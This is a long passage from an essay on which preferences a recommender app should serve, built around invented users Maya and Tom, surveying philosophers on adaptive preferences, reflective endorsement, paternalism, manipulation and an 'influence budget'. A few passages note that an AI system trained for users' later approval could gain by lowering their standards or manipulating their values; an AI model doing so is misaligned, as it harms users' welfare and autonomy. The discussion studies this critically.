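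In a later comment, *Advertising and Welfare*, Carl Shapiro (1980) showed that the argument can fail when there is more than one consumer. The argument assumes that the people who bought the product before the advertising would value it most afterwards. Suppose instead that the advertising attracts 50 new subscribers who now value the app at $15 each, while the higher price drives away 40 who value it at $10 each. By the new tastes, the app has gained $750 of value and lost $400. The $350 difference is more than the $201 cost of the advertising.

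The two standards can also agree simply because people end up with less of every good. Ian Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* describes sellers who give up some of their own goods to pay for advertising, which makes buyers accept worse terms of trade. The sellers end up with more of every good. Since the total hasn't grown, the buyers have less of each and are worse off by their old tastes, their new ones or any other normal tastes. Steedman stresses that this is a special case and that the two standards may disagree, and he warns that even agreement may not be enough if one of them rests on false beliefs about the product.

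Where both standards agree, nobody needs to choose between them. This is useful in other cases even if Fisher, McGowan and Shapiro are right about advertising. Maya wanted 20 minutes a day when she installed the app and now says she would choose 40, so 90 minutes is too much by either standard. A critic of the app can say so without deciding which of her preferences has authority. Tom's old and new preferences conflict, so his case still requires a choice.

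### Making users easy to please

The most serious objection to serving later preferences is that a company could do it by lowering people's standards. Suppose the company behind Maya's app could satisfy her either by paying good cooks to film better lessons or by gradually accustoming her to cheap clips until she wants nothing better. If only her later preferences count, the second way is as good as the first, and it costs less. An AI system trained to win its users' later approval would also have an incentive to lower their standards.

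Harman gives an extreme example of a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and seriously harm herself, but leave her happy with those choices and glad she took it. She replies that this gladness would be unreasonable, and so would not be a reason to take the drug. That seems right, but we can't judge the gladness unreasonable by her later preferences, since they all favour the drug. We need some other standard, perhaps what she would endorse on reflection or what is good for her. A defender who appeals to such a standard is no longer relying on later preferences alone.

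Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later person would rule out too much. It would stop the company from succeeding by lowering Maya's standards, because the earlier Maya, who wanted good cooking lessons, would object. But it would also rule out Tom's opera, which the earlier Tom never wanted. Sugden's criterion gives the company no credit for making people easier to please, because that doesn't give them any more opportunities. But it doesn't rule out the practice either, as long as the good lessons remain in the catalogue, even if Maya ignores them.

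Defenders of serving later preferences can fairly reply that becoming easier to please isn't always bad. People take up meditation partly to want less, and many are grateful for the result. But a contented meditator and a user whose standards an app has worn down may report the same satisfaction. To tell them apart, we would have to know what each wanted at the start, how the change came about, or what they lost by it, and we can't learn any of this from their later preferences.

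### What this means for Maya and Tom

On this view, the app has served Tom well because he now loves opera and is glad of the change, even though he never asked for it. His gladness is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because he might have been equally glad if the app had made him a jazz fan instead. Still, nothing about his case suggests that he is worse off, and it would be strange to say the app failed him.

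Whether the app serves Maya well depends on how we determine what she wants now. If we go by the 90 minutes she watches, the app gives her exactly what she wants. If we go by the 40 minutes she says she would choose, it fails her by giving her more than twice that. The second reading is more plausible, because even she now thinks she watches too much. On either reading, the shift in her preference from 20 minutes to 40 doesn't count against the app. But if her later preferences are the only test, it would be equally good for the company to close the gap between 40 and 90 by helping her stop sooner or by continuing as it is until she says she wants 90.

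## The case for serving what people endorse on reflection, or what is good for them

If the app carried on until Maya said she wanted 90 minutes a day, a critic could still ask whether she approved of wanting that, and whether it did her any good. The first question reflects the standard that a product should serve the wants its users would endorse on reflection, and the second that it should leave them better off, whatever they want. Under either standard, the fact that Maya had a want before she used the app, or has it now, is not enough reason to serve it.

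### Wants about wants

Frankfurt set out the theory behind reflective endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, such as Maya's for another clip, from second-order desires about them. He cared most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

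Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who each want both to take the drug and to abstain. The unwilling addict wants her desire to abstain to win, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. Both may take the drug. Maya could resemble either of them at eleven at night, when she wants both to sleep and to watch another clip. If she wants her desire for sleep to win, she loses something each time she keeps watching, even if she enjoys the clip.

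Brown uses this distinction to criticise feeds. He treats acting on desires we endorse as one dimension of authenticity. Feeds rely mainly on behaviour, which doesn't reveal whether people endorse what they are doing. A man who lights a cigarette, for example, may be enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

Brown concludes that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design. That is too strong for users like Tom, who wants to listen to opera and approves of wanting to. A feed that follows his behaviour also gives him what he endorses. But Brown's conclusion fits people whose desires conflict. When Maya watches instead of sleeping, the app records what she watched but not her desire to sleep, so it offers her more of the same. Surveys and feed controls could supply some of the missing information.

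### What a feed can teach its users

The other dimension of authenticity Brown discusses is self-understanding. We can't follow the desires we endorse without knowing what they are, and we often need other people to help us find out. A mother might ask a son who plans to become an oncologist how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Brown thinks a feed can prompt the same kind of thought.

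He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and seldom thinks about his attraction to men. Hao notices that his feed shows him a lot of content for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his behaviour must resemble theirs, and begins to want to explore that side of himself. Something similar happened to Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic".

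The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to this way of learning about oneself. His example is the Amazon Halo, a health band that predicts its wearer's emotions from tone of voice. A wearer who says he is angry on the basis of the band's prediction has, in Doyle's view, stopped making up his own mind. Brown replies that Hao and House still made up their own minds, because they took the recommendations as a reason to ask a question and then answered it themselves.

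They could still have misunderstood why the system showed them that content. Brown's other invented user, Farah, grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. Her feed shows her content for conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she must still behave like one and reduces contact with her relatives. But the system may have chosen the content only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she doesn't have. Hao might be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. However, he already knew he was bisexual and could benefit from the question anyway.

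Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices and users to have more control, though he sees that more control could make users miss some discoveries. If House had picked everything herself, she would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. A feed that offered people only what they already endorsed would also have kept Tom from opera, so the standard has to allow for wants that people haven't yet had a chance to consider.

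### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say that nudges should leave people better off, "as judged by themselves". Nudges are interventions, such as reminders and default settings, that steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, considers what this standard means when a nudge might change people's judgement.

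In many cases, people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it. Luke has heart disease, wants to take his medicine and sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Other people have a problem with self-control. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. When the government puts pictures of very sick smokers on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, and he quits. Luke and Ted would both approve of the nudge before and after it, so we don't have to decide whether their earlier or later judgement counts.

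Sugden, the economist who proposed judging by opportunities, accepted that the test works for self-control problems but doubted that many people would admit to having one. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70 per cent agreed that they had a self-control issue and 22 per cent disagreed. This is weak evidence, because the question opened with the statement that many others believe they have such an issue, which invites agreement, and because most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat".

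The test doesn't work well when the nudge itself produces the preference. Sunstein imagines a woman enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. If the default had been an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have felt the same about that one. We can't choose the default by asking what she wanted beforehand, because she had no preference, and asking her afterwards doesn't help, because she will approve of whichever plan she has.

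Sunstein points out that the test still rules out some nudges. Suppose an employer rearranges its cafeteria so that salads are easiest to reach, and a worker who used to enjoy high-calorie meals comes to enjoy salad. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. But he admits that this may not be entirely comforting when the designer can change people's preferences, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, when the broken hero loves Big Brother. Sunstein thinks that to choose among the outcomes people would approve of, we have to ask directly about their welfare, or look at what informed people pick when they choose actively rather than accept a default.

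### When an experience changes the person who judges it

Some experiences affect people's judgement much more than a default does. In a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul defined transformative experiences as those that teach a person what something is like, which she could only learn by going through it, and also change her core preferences or the way she lives. Tasting durian for the first time, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, involves only the first change. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, usually involves both. Learning to love opera is at most a modest case.

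Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that Sunstein's test gives no unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. Considering welfare directly may settle such cases, though they take seriously the worry that the goods on each side can't be measured on a common scale.

In the usual theory of rational choice, a person rates each possible outcome, weights each rating by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains that someone facing a transformative experience may be unable to rate the outcome because she doesn't yet know what it is like. She also has to decide whether to rate it by the preferences she has now or the ones she will have afterwards.

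The difference is easier to see with invented ratings out of ten for Tom.

| | A year of pop | A year of opera |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by Tom before the change | 7 | 3 |
| Rated by Tom after the change | 4 | 9 |

When Tom subscribed, he knew nothing about the bottom row, and other people can help with that kind of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems rational to look. There is also some evidence that this kind of ignorance is no worse for transformative experiences than for others. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes about as well as those about familiar ones.

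But even if Tom had known all four numbers, he would still have had to choose which row to use, and he couldn't have learned that from more testimony. The same goes for the mystery box if looking inside it changes what people count as good.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the ratings of a person's past, present and future selves. If Tom's two selves count equally, opera wins by 6 to 5.5. If the earlier self gets 60 per cent of the weight, pop wins by 5.8 to 5.4. Paul objects that this treats Tom's future self as though he were somebody else. The proposal also assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such comparisons are difficult. Pettigrew has suggested ways to put the ratings on one scale. Even if they work, somebody still has to set the weights, which in Tom's case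 determine whether opera or pop wins.

Tom also never faced the choice of whether to become an opera lover. According to the encyclopedia, love can transform people through small steps, such as a smile, a coffee and then a dinner, none of which is transformative in itself. The music app moved Tom from film scores to arias in much the same way. There was never a day when he could have stopped to consider the change, so we can't rely on his advance approval.

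### Two tests for reflection

The app may also influence the reflection that is supposed to give us a more independent judgement. Farah thought carefully about who she was, but her feed had given her a false premise. Maya's idea of a normal evening may come largely from what she has watched in the past six months. If many of the clips present staying in and scrolling as a well-earned rest, she may approve of it even after thinking about it for a whole weekend.

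To make her reflection more reliable, Maya could learn how the app chooses clips, spend a few weeks without it, and talk to friends who don't use it. This should expose false beliefs and weaken cravings, but it won't free her values from all outside influence. Before she used the app, they came partly from her parents, school and friends. We don't usually dismiss what people endorse just because they learned it from someone else, so the app's influence alone can't disqualify her judgement. But it is a reason to ask whether she would still endorse the same things if she knew how the app had influenced her.

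Frankfurt's own account is stricter in one respect. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, he says a person can feel a lack of freedom even when his will matches his second-order volitions, if he realises that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Tom might feel this if he learned how gradually the app had led him to opera. Or he might not, since most of us owe some of our favourite music to chance.

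Reflective judgements made at different times can also conflict. A committed meat-eater may think hard about her diet and endorse it, then become a vegetarian over several years, think just as hard and endorse her new diet. Neither judgement has to be hasty or based on a factual mistake. If we ask her to reflect again on which one should count, she will use the values she has then. She has now lived both ways, but living as a vegetarian may have changed how she remembers meat.

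Reflection is still useful because many conflicts come from passing urges and factual errors, which it often removes. When reflective judgements still conflict, a defender of this view needs another way to choose between them, and welfare is an obvious candidate.

### Letting welfare decide

Whether a product is good for its users depends on what makes a life go well. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) discusses three common theories, which base welfare on satisfied preferences, on the quality of people's experiences, or on goods that are worth having whatever a person thinks of them. The first theory leaves us with the original question of which preferences a product should satisfy.

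A theory based on experience does better. We can compare pleasure and distress before and after the app without asking which tastes are the right ones. For Maya, we would count how much she enjoys the clips, how tired she feels the next morning, and whether she is anxious when she can't check her phone. People often misjudge in advance how they will feel. Sunstein mentions research on people who think they would be happier in California and may be wrong.

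However, people care about more than how they feel. Sunstein describes a man who works long hours in public service and doesn't enjoy it much, but wouldn't want to do anything else. He also describes a professional tennis player who no longer finds tennis fun but wants to see how good she can get. It would be strange to conclude that they should both find something more pleasant to do. A feed designed only to produce pleasant feelings might draw the tennis player away from practice, and its designers would count this as a success.

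This supports including other goods, such as health, friendship, knowledge and skill. A list of goods can explain why Maya might be worse off even if she enjoys every clip, because she has stopped going to her class and phoning her friend. It can also explain what Tom has gained apart from pleasure, since he now understands a difficult art form and can follow a plot in Italian. A company also can't meet this standard just by making its users easier to please, as it could if only their later preferences counted.

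One list is hard to apply to different people. Sunstein objects that such theories tend to underplay how much reasonable people differ in the lives they want. An hour alone with silly videos might be bad for someone who is losing touch with her friends but good for a nurse who has talked to patients all day. We also can't use the list to work out how much skill is worth an hour of sleep. The list is most useful when a product damages several goods at once and gives little in return.

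### Contentment with too little

The best-known argument against relying on people's own satisfaction comes from the study of poverty. Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences as the result of people adjusting to what seems possible. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with the hardship that the resulting contentment can hide. Sen argued that people who are deprived for a long time often scale down their desires to what they can hope to get, so they may say they are satisfied even when they are hungry or ill. Nussbaum wrote about poor women in India who had accepted bad conditions without complaint because nothing had led them to expect better. Both concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well and move about safely.

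An app does not put its users in anything like that position. But if Maya's evening class closed and she came to prefer staying on her sofa, her contentment could hide a smaller loss in the same way.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He took no position on whether the usual examples are bad for the people concerned. A comparison makes his claim plausible. Suppose Maya spends every evening watching clips because her class closed, and her neighbour does the same because she has never wanted anything else. If this is bad for Maya because she sees nobody and learns nothing, it is bad for her neighbour too, even though the neighbour's preference didn't adapt to anything. Adapting can also be good for people. A runner who injures his knee and comes to love swimming is better off than one who spends years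 wishing he could run.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by identifying a mistake that people make in only some adaptive preferences, when they change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. Maya would make this mistake if she had always valued the app for helping her learn to cook, and now counted watching a stranger drop a cake as learning to cook. She could still say that she valued the app for the same reason, but she would mean something different by it. The runner doesn't make this mistake if he simply finds that he likes the water.

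Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal of a preference, on reflection, to decide whether it is worth pursuing. This fits the runner well. It is less helpful for the people Sen had in mind, because the conditions that lowered their hopes may also have affected how they appraise what they want.

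Dorsey seems right about what makes a life go badly, but adaptation still matters as evidence. Someone with few alternatives may say she is content whether or not she is doing well, so her answer is weaker evidence of how she is doing than it would be if she had more to choose from. That is a reason to check how she sleeps and whom she sees, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong.

### The charge of paternalism

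A company that serves its users' good rather than their wishes can be accused of paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own benefit. John Stuart Mill held that society may never coerce an adult merely for his own good. His main reason was that an ordinary person knows far more about his own life than outsiders can, and they have to rely on general assumptions that may not fit his case. An app's six-month record of Maya's evenings might not show that she watched clips until two last night because her father is in hospital.

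The philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks what happens to our self-respect when others keep manipulating our choices to promote what they see as our interests, even if they are right. This concern applies particularly to feeds, because users can't easily notice that the order of the clips has changed, or object to the reason for it.

Sunstein accepts the label of paternalist but distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A satnav is paternalistic about means, since its designers assume it can find a better route than the driver can, but the driver still chooses where to go. If Maya says she wants to stop after 40 minutes and the app helps her do so, it is likewise paternalistic only about means. It would be paternalistic about ends if it stopped her after 20 because its designers think pranks are a waste of a life.

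The distinction becomes less clear when we ask what somebody's ends are. The economist Douglas Bernheim uses the example of Norma, who wants an apple but picks the wrong box and gets a pear. Her mistake is about means. But as Sunstein points out, she probably wants the apple because she expects it to taste good or be healthy, and she could be wrong about that too. Similarly, Maya may want clips to help her relax, and want to relax so that she has a good day tomorrow. If we describe her end as having a good life, almost any interference will count as help with the means, so the distinction protects her only if we describe her ends roughly as she would.

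The best reply to the charge is that an app has to show some clip first, and any order it uses will affect what Maya watches. Ranking by predicted viewing time is no more respectful of her choices than ranking by what she says she wants. Mill's argument is about using power against someone's will. It doesn't forbid a company to consider her sleep when deciding what to show at midnight, as long as the company tells her and lets her change the setting. This reply doesn't justify locking her out of the app.

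Sunstein himself would presume that people are the best judges of what is good for them when they have adequate information and are sufficiently free of biases such as present bias. Evidence that a choice seriously damages their lives, for instance by making them ill for very little benefit, can override this presumption. That seems a reasonable compromise, but he wrote it for regulators, and a company that earns money from viewing time is a less trustworthy judge. It could easily persuade itself that more viewing is good for its users because they need to relax. Its claims about their welfare should therefore carry little weight unless someone outside the company can check them.

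### Maya's evenings and Tom's opera

The app shows Maya clips for 90 minutes a day, so it fails her by this standard whether she would settle on 20 minutes or 60 after thinking it over. It would meet the standard if she endorsed the 90 minutes after learning how it chooses clips and spending some time without it, but nothing she has said suggests she would.

Whether the app is good for her depends on what she would otherwise have done with the extra 70 minutes. If they come out of her sleep, her evening class and her calls to a friend, she has lost some health, skill and friendship, and the pleasure of the clips probably doesn't make up for that. If she used to spend the same time watching television that she barely enjoyed, she has lost very little. The app's records can't distinguish these cases, because they cover only her time in the app.

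Tom's love of opera meets both standards. He has thought about it and approves of it, and it gives him pleasure, knowledge and a reason to go out. He has no complaint unless the tickets are putting him in debt. If he learned that the company had steered him towards opera because opera lovers rarely cancel their subscriptions, he might still be glad to love it, and it would be just as good for him.

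## The case for limiting how a system may change people

Someone could agree that opera is good for Tom and still object to how the company got him to love it. Such objections suggest another answer to whose preferences a product should serve. On this view, the answer depends on how the person's preferences changed, and no set of preferences has final authority just because it came earlier or later. A company may serve new preferences if it respected certain limits in bringing them about.

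An example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) helps explain the appeal of this view. A man is firmly against adopting a child because he values his friends and the evening club he helps run for disabled adults. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees to adopt. Within months he loves the child so much that when he learns about these methods, he says he is happy that the government used them. His later preferences and his considered judgement both favour the adoption, and he may well be better off. His earlier preferences oppose it, but they would also have opposed it if a friend had changed his mind by introducing him to her adopted son, so the objection is to the methods the government used on him.

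### The fox and the grapes

Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a 1983 book with the same title, he treats the fable as a problem for utilitarians who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes. But he thinks they're sour only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him.

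Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately shape their wants to fit what they can have, which he called character planning. A violinist who injures her hand and sets out to love conducting would be an example. Elster thought that the fox's kind of change undermines autonomy and the violinist's doesn't, but he had trouble explaining the difference. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers three explanations and rejects them all:

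- The fox's preference had a cause. But so did the violinist's.
- The fox's preference changed unconsciously. But hunger and tiredness also arise without anyone deciding to have them, and they don't threaten our autonomy.
- The violinist was following a second-order preference and the fox wasn't. But second-order preferences can be suspect too. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. If she succeeds, she hardly seems more autonomous.

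Colburn argues that autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and that covert influence undermines it. In his sense, an influence is covert if it explains someone's preference only as long as she doesn't know about it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If they found out about the frames, they might find their own reasons to want ice cream, or they might come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone would no longer explain their preference. The fox's change is also covert, because he couldn't sincerely think the grapes sour while knowing that he thought so only because they were out of reach. The violinist's change isn't covert, because she knows exactly why she took up conducting.

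Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. An everyday case seems to support him. A teacher wants a shy pupil to enjoy speaking in class, so for a month she calls on him only when she can see he knows the answer. He comes to enjoy it and thinks this is because he is good at it. Her plan would probably have failed if he had known about it, but few people would say she wronged him. Colburn could accept that she slightly reduced the pupil's autonomy for a good purpose, but then we would need to know which purposes justify doing that.

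### A cafeteria rearranged for each person

Sunstein's cafeteria put salads within easy reach of everyone. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asks what would happen if the food were in a different place for each person who walked in. Apps routinely do something similar, changing the options and their presentation according to what the company knows about each user. Susser calls these systems adaptive choice architectures. He defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decisions, and he thinks these systems make us very susceptible to it because we stop noticing tools once we are used to them. Martin Heidegger observed that someone hammering attends to the nail and not the hammer. Maya likewise attends to the clips and not the software, even though the software, unlike a hammer, selects what she attends to.

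Susser gives two examples from other researchers. When the fitness app Garmin Connect detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decrease beside a list of ten healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Uber used to show its drivers maps that marked areas of high demand in colour and gave the exact extra pay on offer. In October 2015 it removed the pay figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours could keep following them without knowing what they would earn.

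These influences are hidden in a broader sense than Colburn's. An Uber driver could notice that the figures had gone and still drive towards the red areas. Much of a feed's influence probably also goes unnoticed but would still work if users noticed it. Susser's definition therefore covers more of what worries people about apps. It may also cover too much, because people often want tools they don't have to think about, as Susser acknowledges. But personalisation makes hidden influence harder to challenge, because Maya's friends each see a different feed, whereas customers in a cafeteria can all see that the cakes are by the till. Susser concludes that companies should be fully transparent about these systems and owe their users a strict duty of care.

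### Five tests of acceptable influence

Hiddenness is only one feature that might make an influence unacceptable. The table applies five possible tests to four cases: Maya's app, Tom's app, a teacher and an advertiser. The teacher gets a class of fourteen-year-olds to love novels. The advertiser sells Pongo Peach, a cosmetic in an example of Crisp's. Its buyers say they want to look good, but they buy it because the advertising has linked it to their unconscious desire for adventure. Most people would probably object to Maya's app and the advertiser but not to Tom's app or the teacher.

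| Test | Maya's app | Tom's app | Teacher | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: would it work if the person knew how? | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Reasons: does it give her something to weigh? | Fail | Fail | Partly | Fail |
| Exit: can she leave? | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Weakness: does it work without exploiting one? | Fail | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
| Consent: did she agree to this kind of change? | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Fail |

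The openness test gives the right result for the advertiser because, as Crisp pointed out, the link between a cosmetic and adventure looks silly once someone states it openly. But the test is too easy on Maya's app. She could read a full account of how it ranks clips and still be watching at midnight, just as smokers who know all about nicotine keep smoking. The test is also too hard on the teacher who helped the shy pupil.

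Franklin and colleagues cite Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. That counts against Maya's app and the advertiser, but nobody argued Tom into loving opera either. He came to love it by hearing one aria after another. If hearing an aria gave him a reason to like opera, then watching a funny prank gives Maya a reason to like pranks. Teachers also rely on more than argument. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that moral education should shape desires through habit back to Aristotle, and a teacher who stops reading aloud at the most exciting moment is trying to interest her class in novels without giving them an argument.

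Testing whether people can leave gives the wrong answer in three of the four cases. Maya can delete the app tonight, and readers can turn the page on an advertisement, but the law requires the fourteen-year-olds to be in school. The test does better on Maya if we ask how hard it would be to leave, since her friends send her clips and she no longer has an evening class to go back to. Asking whether people could undo the change also has problems. Tom can't decide to stop loving opera, and nobody would object to teaching children to read because they can't unlearn it.

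A test of whether the product relies on a weakness fits the four cases best. Maya's app relies on tiredness and present bias, while Tom's relies on nothing worse than curiosity. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. A desire for adventure isn't obviously one. Children's wish to please adults makes them easy to mislead, but it also makes them easier to teach, and teachers use it when they hand out gold stars. The test might also miss a company that slowly accustoms Maya to cheap clips, since that relies on the same general ability to get used to things that helped the injured runner to love swimming. Looking only for an intention to exploit people isn't enough either, because ranking software can learn that pranks do well at midnight without anyone having planned to target tired people.

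An adult who signs up for a course on opera has agreed to let someone change her taste. She can agree without knowing what loving opera is like, because she is agreeing to a kind of change, not a particular result. Consent may even excuse covert methods. In a note to *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn imagines someone who has failed to change himself openly and turns to an expert in covert techniques. But the fourteen-year-olds never agreed to the lessons. Whether Tom agreed depends on whether signing up on a page that says "discover new music" counts as consent. If it does, Maya may also have agreed when she accepted terms that let the app personalise what she sees.

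None of the tests is reliable alone, so we might combine them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power an AI system has to shape people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for disclosure, reversibility, reflective endorsement, ways to contest its influence, and independent measures of well-being. This would explain why we should expect more of Maya's app than of a single magazine advertisement, but not why we accept so much influence from teachers. We may accept it partly because parents and colleagues can see what a teacher is doing and stop her, and because she gains little if her pupils come to love novels.

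### Preferences about how preferences change

People also disagree about which methods they mind. Franklin and colleagues call preferences about how one's preferences form "preference-change preferences". Maya might wish she liked reading more (a second-order preference) but not want an app to use guilt to change her. Someone else might welcome the guilt. A company could therefore ask its users which methods they accept. Franklin and colleagues think people have strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. They see a related concern in the draft EU AI Act's ban on harmful subliminal techniques.

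The paper also questions whether informed and unhurried thought is the best guide to what someone really wants. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, not calm ones. Defining someone's true preferences as the calm ones already takes a side on a question she may have her own view about.

People's preferences about how their preferences change can also change. After six months, Maya may no longer mind that the app chooses what she watches, and we would again have to choose between her earlier and later views. Her earlier view should count for more here than her earlier taste in videos did, because a company shouldn't be able to get her permission to influence her by first influencing her. But before she used the app, she may have known too little about feeds to have a view.

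### Which changes are legitimate?

In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts, the researcher Nora Ammann asks what makes a change in someone's values legitimate. Legitimacy here depends on how the change happens, not on whether the new values are good, much as an election can be fair whoever wins. Ammann argues that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change, so they risk both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. A 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same case.

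Rules against manipulation address only the first risk. A music app that played Tom only pop wouldn't manipulate him, but might keep him from ever loving opera. One natural suggestion is that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person steers it and can stop or redirect it. Tom would then be a mixed case, because he chose to keep listening each evening but never went looking for opera.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning what one wants from genuine value change. Someone who discovers that sailing makes her sick will want to do less of it because she knows more, and we may not have to ask whether that change is legitimate. An AI assistant could handle such cases by aiming for what people would want if they were better informed or thought harder. But even informed preferences can change through drift, deliberate choice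 or a transformative experience, and the new ones are then no more rational or better informed than the old. If the assistant serves whatever people want at the moment, it may end up manipulating them. To avoid this, its designers would need to know which changes are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues note that this is still under debate.

The distinction settles easy cases, such as Maya's switch to five-minute cooking lessons, but it doesn't settle Tom's. He may have learned that he would always have enjoyed opera, or he may have become someone who enjoys it. Remembering what he was like before wouldn't help him tell which, because he had never seriously tried listening to opera.

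Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, rather than simply match people's preferences. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets their values change through acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. This is a good description of how a human assistant should behave, and it covers both of Ammann's risks. But we still need to know which forms of change are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide the standards collectively.

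### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose to limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with a baseline. At each time t, they measure a gap:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, π for the way the system behaves, and π₀ for the baseline. E means the expected value and d is a measure of distance. So Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences we would expect her to have with the system and those we would expect her to have under the baseline. The proposal sets two limits on it:

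Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is the influence budget for the whole period up to time T, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one step. The invented figures below show how many minutes a day Maya would choose to watch in each of six months. She moves in with the keen cook in the third month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the app | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
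| With the app | 20 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The gaps add up to 40. With a budget of 45 and a limit of 10 on each month's gap, the app stays within both limits for six months. If the same budget has to cover a seventh month, the total reaches 50 and the app exceeds the budget, although Maya's preferences haven't changed since the fourth month. A lasting change therefore keeps using up the budget every month, so Tom's love of opera would eventually exhaust any fixed budget.

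Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to restrict the speed of change, but it restricts the size of the gap. A gap of ten minutes would pass even if it opened overnight. To limit speed, they would need to compare each month's gap with the previous month's. Using expected values can also hide the app's influence. If the app were equally likely to leave Maya wanting 60 minutes or none, the average would be 30, the same as without the app, and the formula would show no influence. These problems look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch that leaves open the distance measure, the limits and the baseline.

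A more basic problem is that distance is measured the same way for good and bad changes, so a shift towards opera could use as much of the budget as a shift towards pranks. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. One is that a system shouldn't worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences. This would count against Garmin's disguised advertisement. Another limits conflict between people's short-term wants and their longer-term commitments.

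Kanwal and Tran also require reflective endorsement, which they measure by the person's final preferences. They set a limit on how strongly she would then prefer some readily available alternative to what actually happened. But the system helped form those final preferences, so this test has the same weakness as any test that relies on later approval. Pettigrew's adoptive father would pass it, and so would the company if it had made Maya easy to please. Kanwal and Tran mention that people could instead give their endorsement over a period, but this would help only if the period began before the system had much effect.

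Pettigrew raises the same timing problem for theories of autonomy that rely on endorsement. If people need to endorse their preferences only while they have them, an addict can count as autonomous. If people must have endorsed their preferences beforehand, many parents can't count as autonomous, because they didn't value parenthood until they had a child.

The influence budget partly makes up for this weakness. If the limits keep Maya's preferences close to what they would have been anyway, the app won't have changed her much by the time she gives her final approval. This makes the choice of baseline crucial.

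### No neutral baseline

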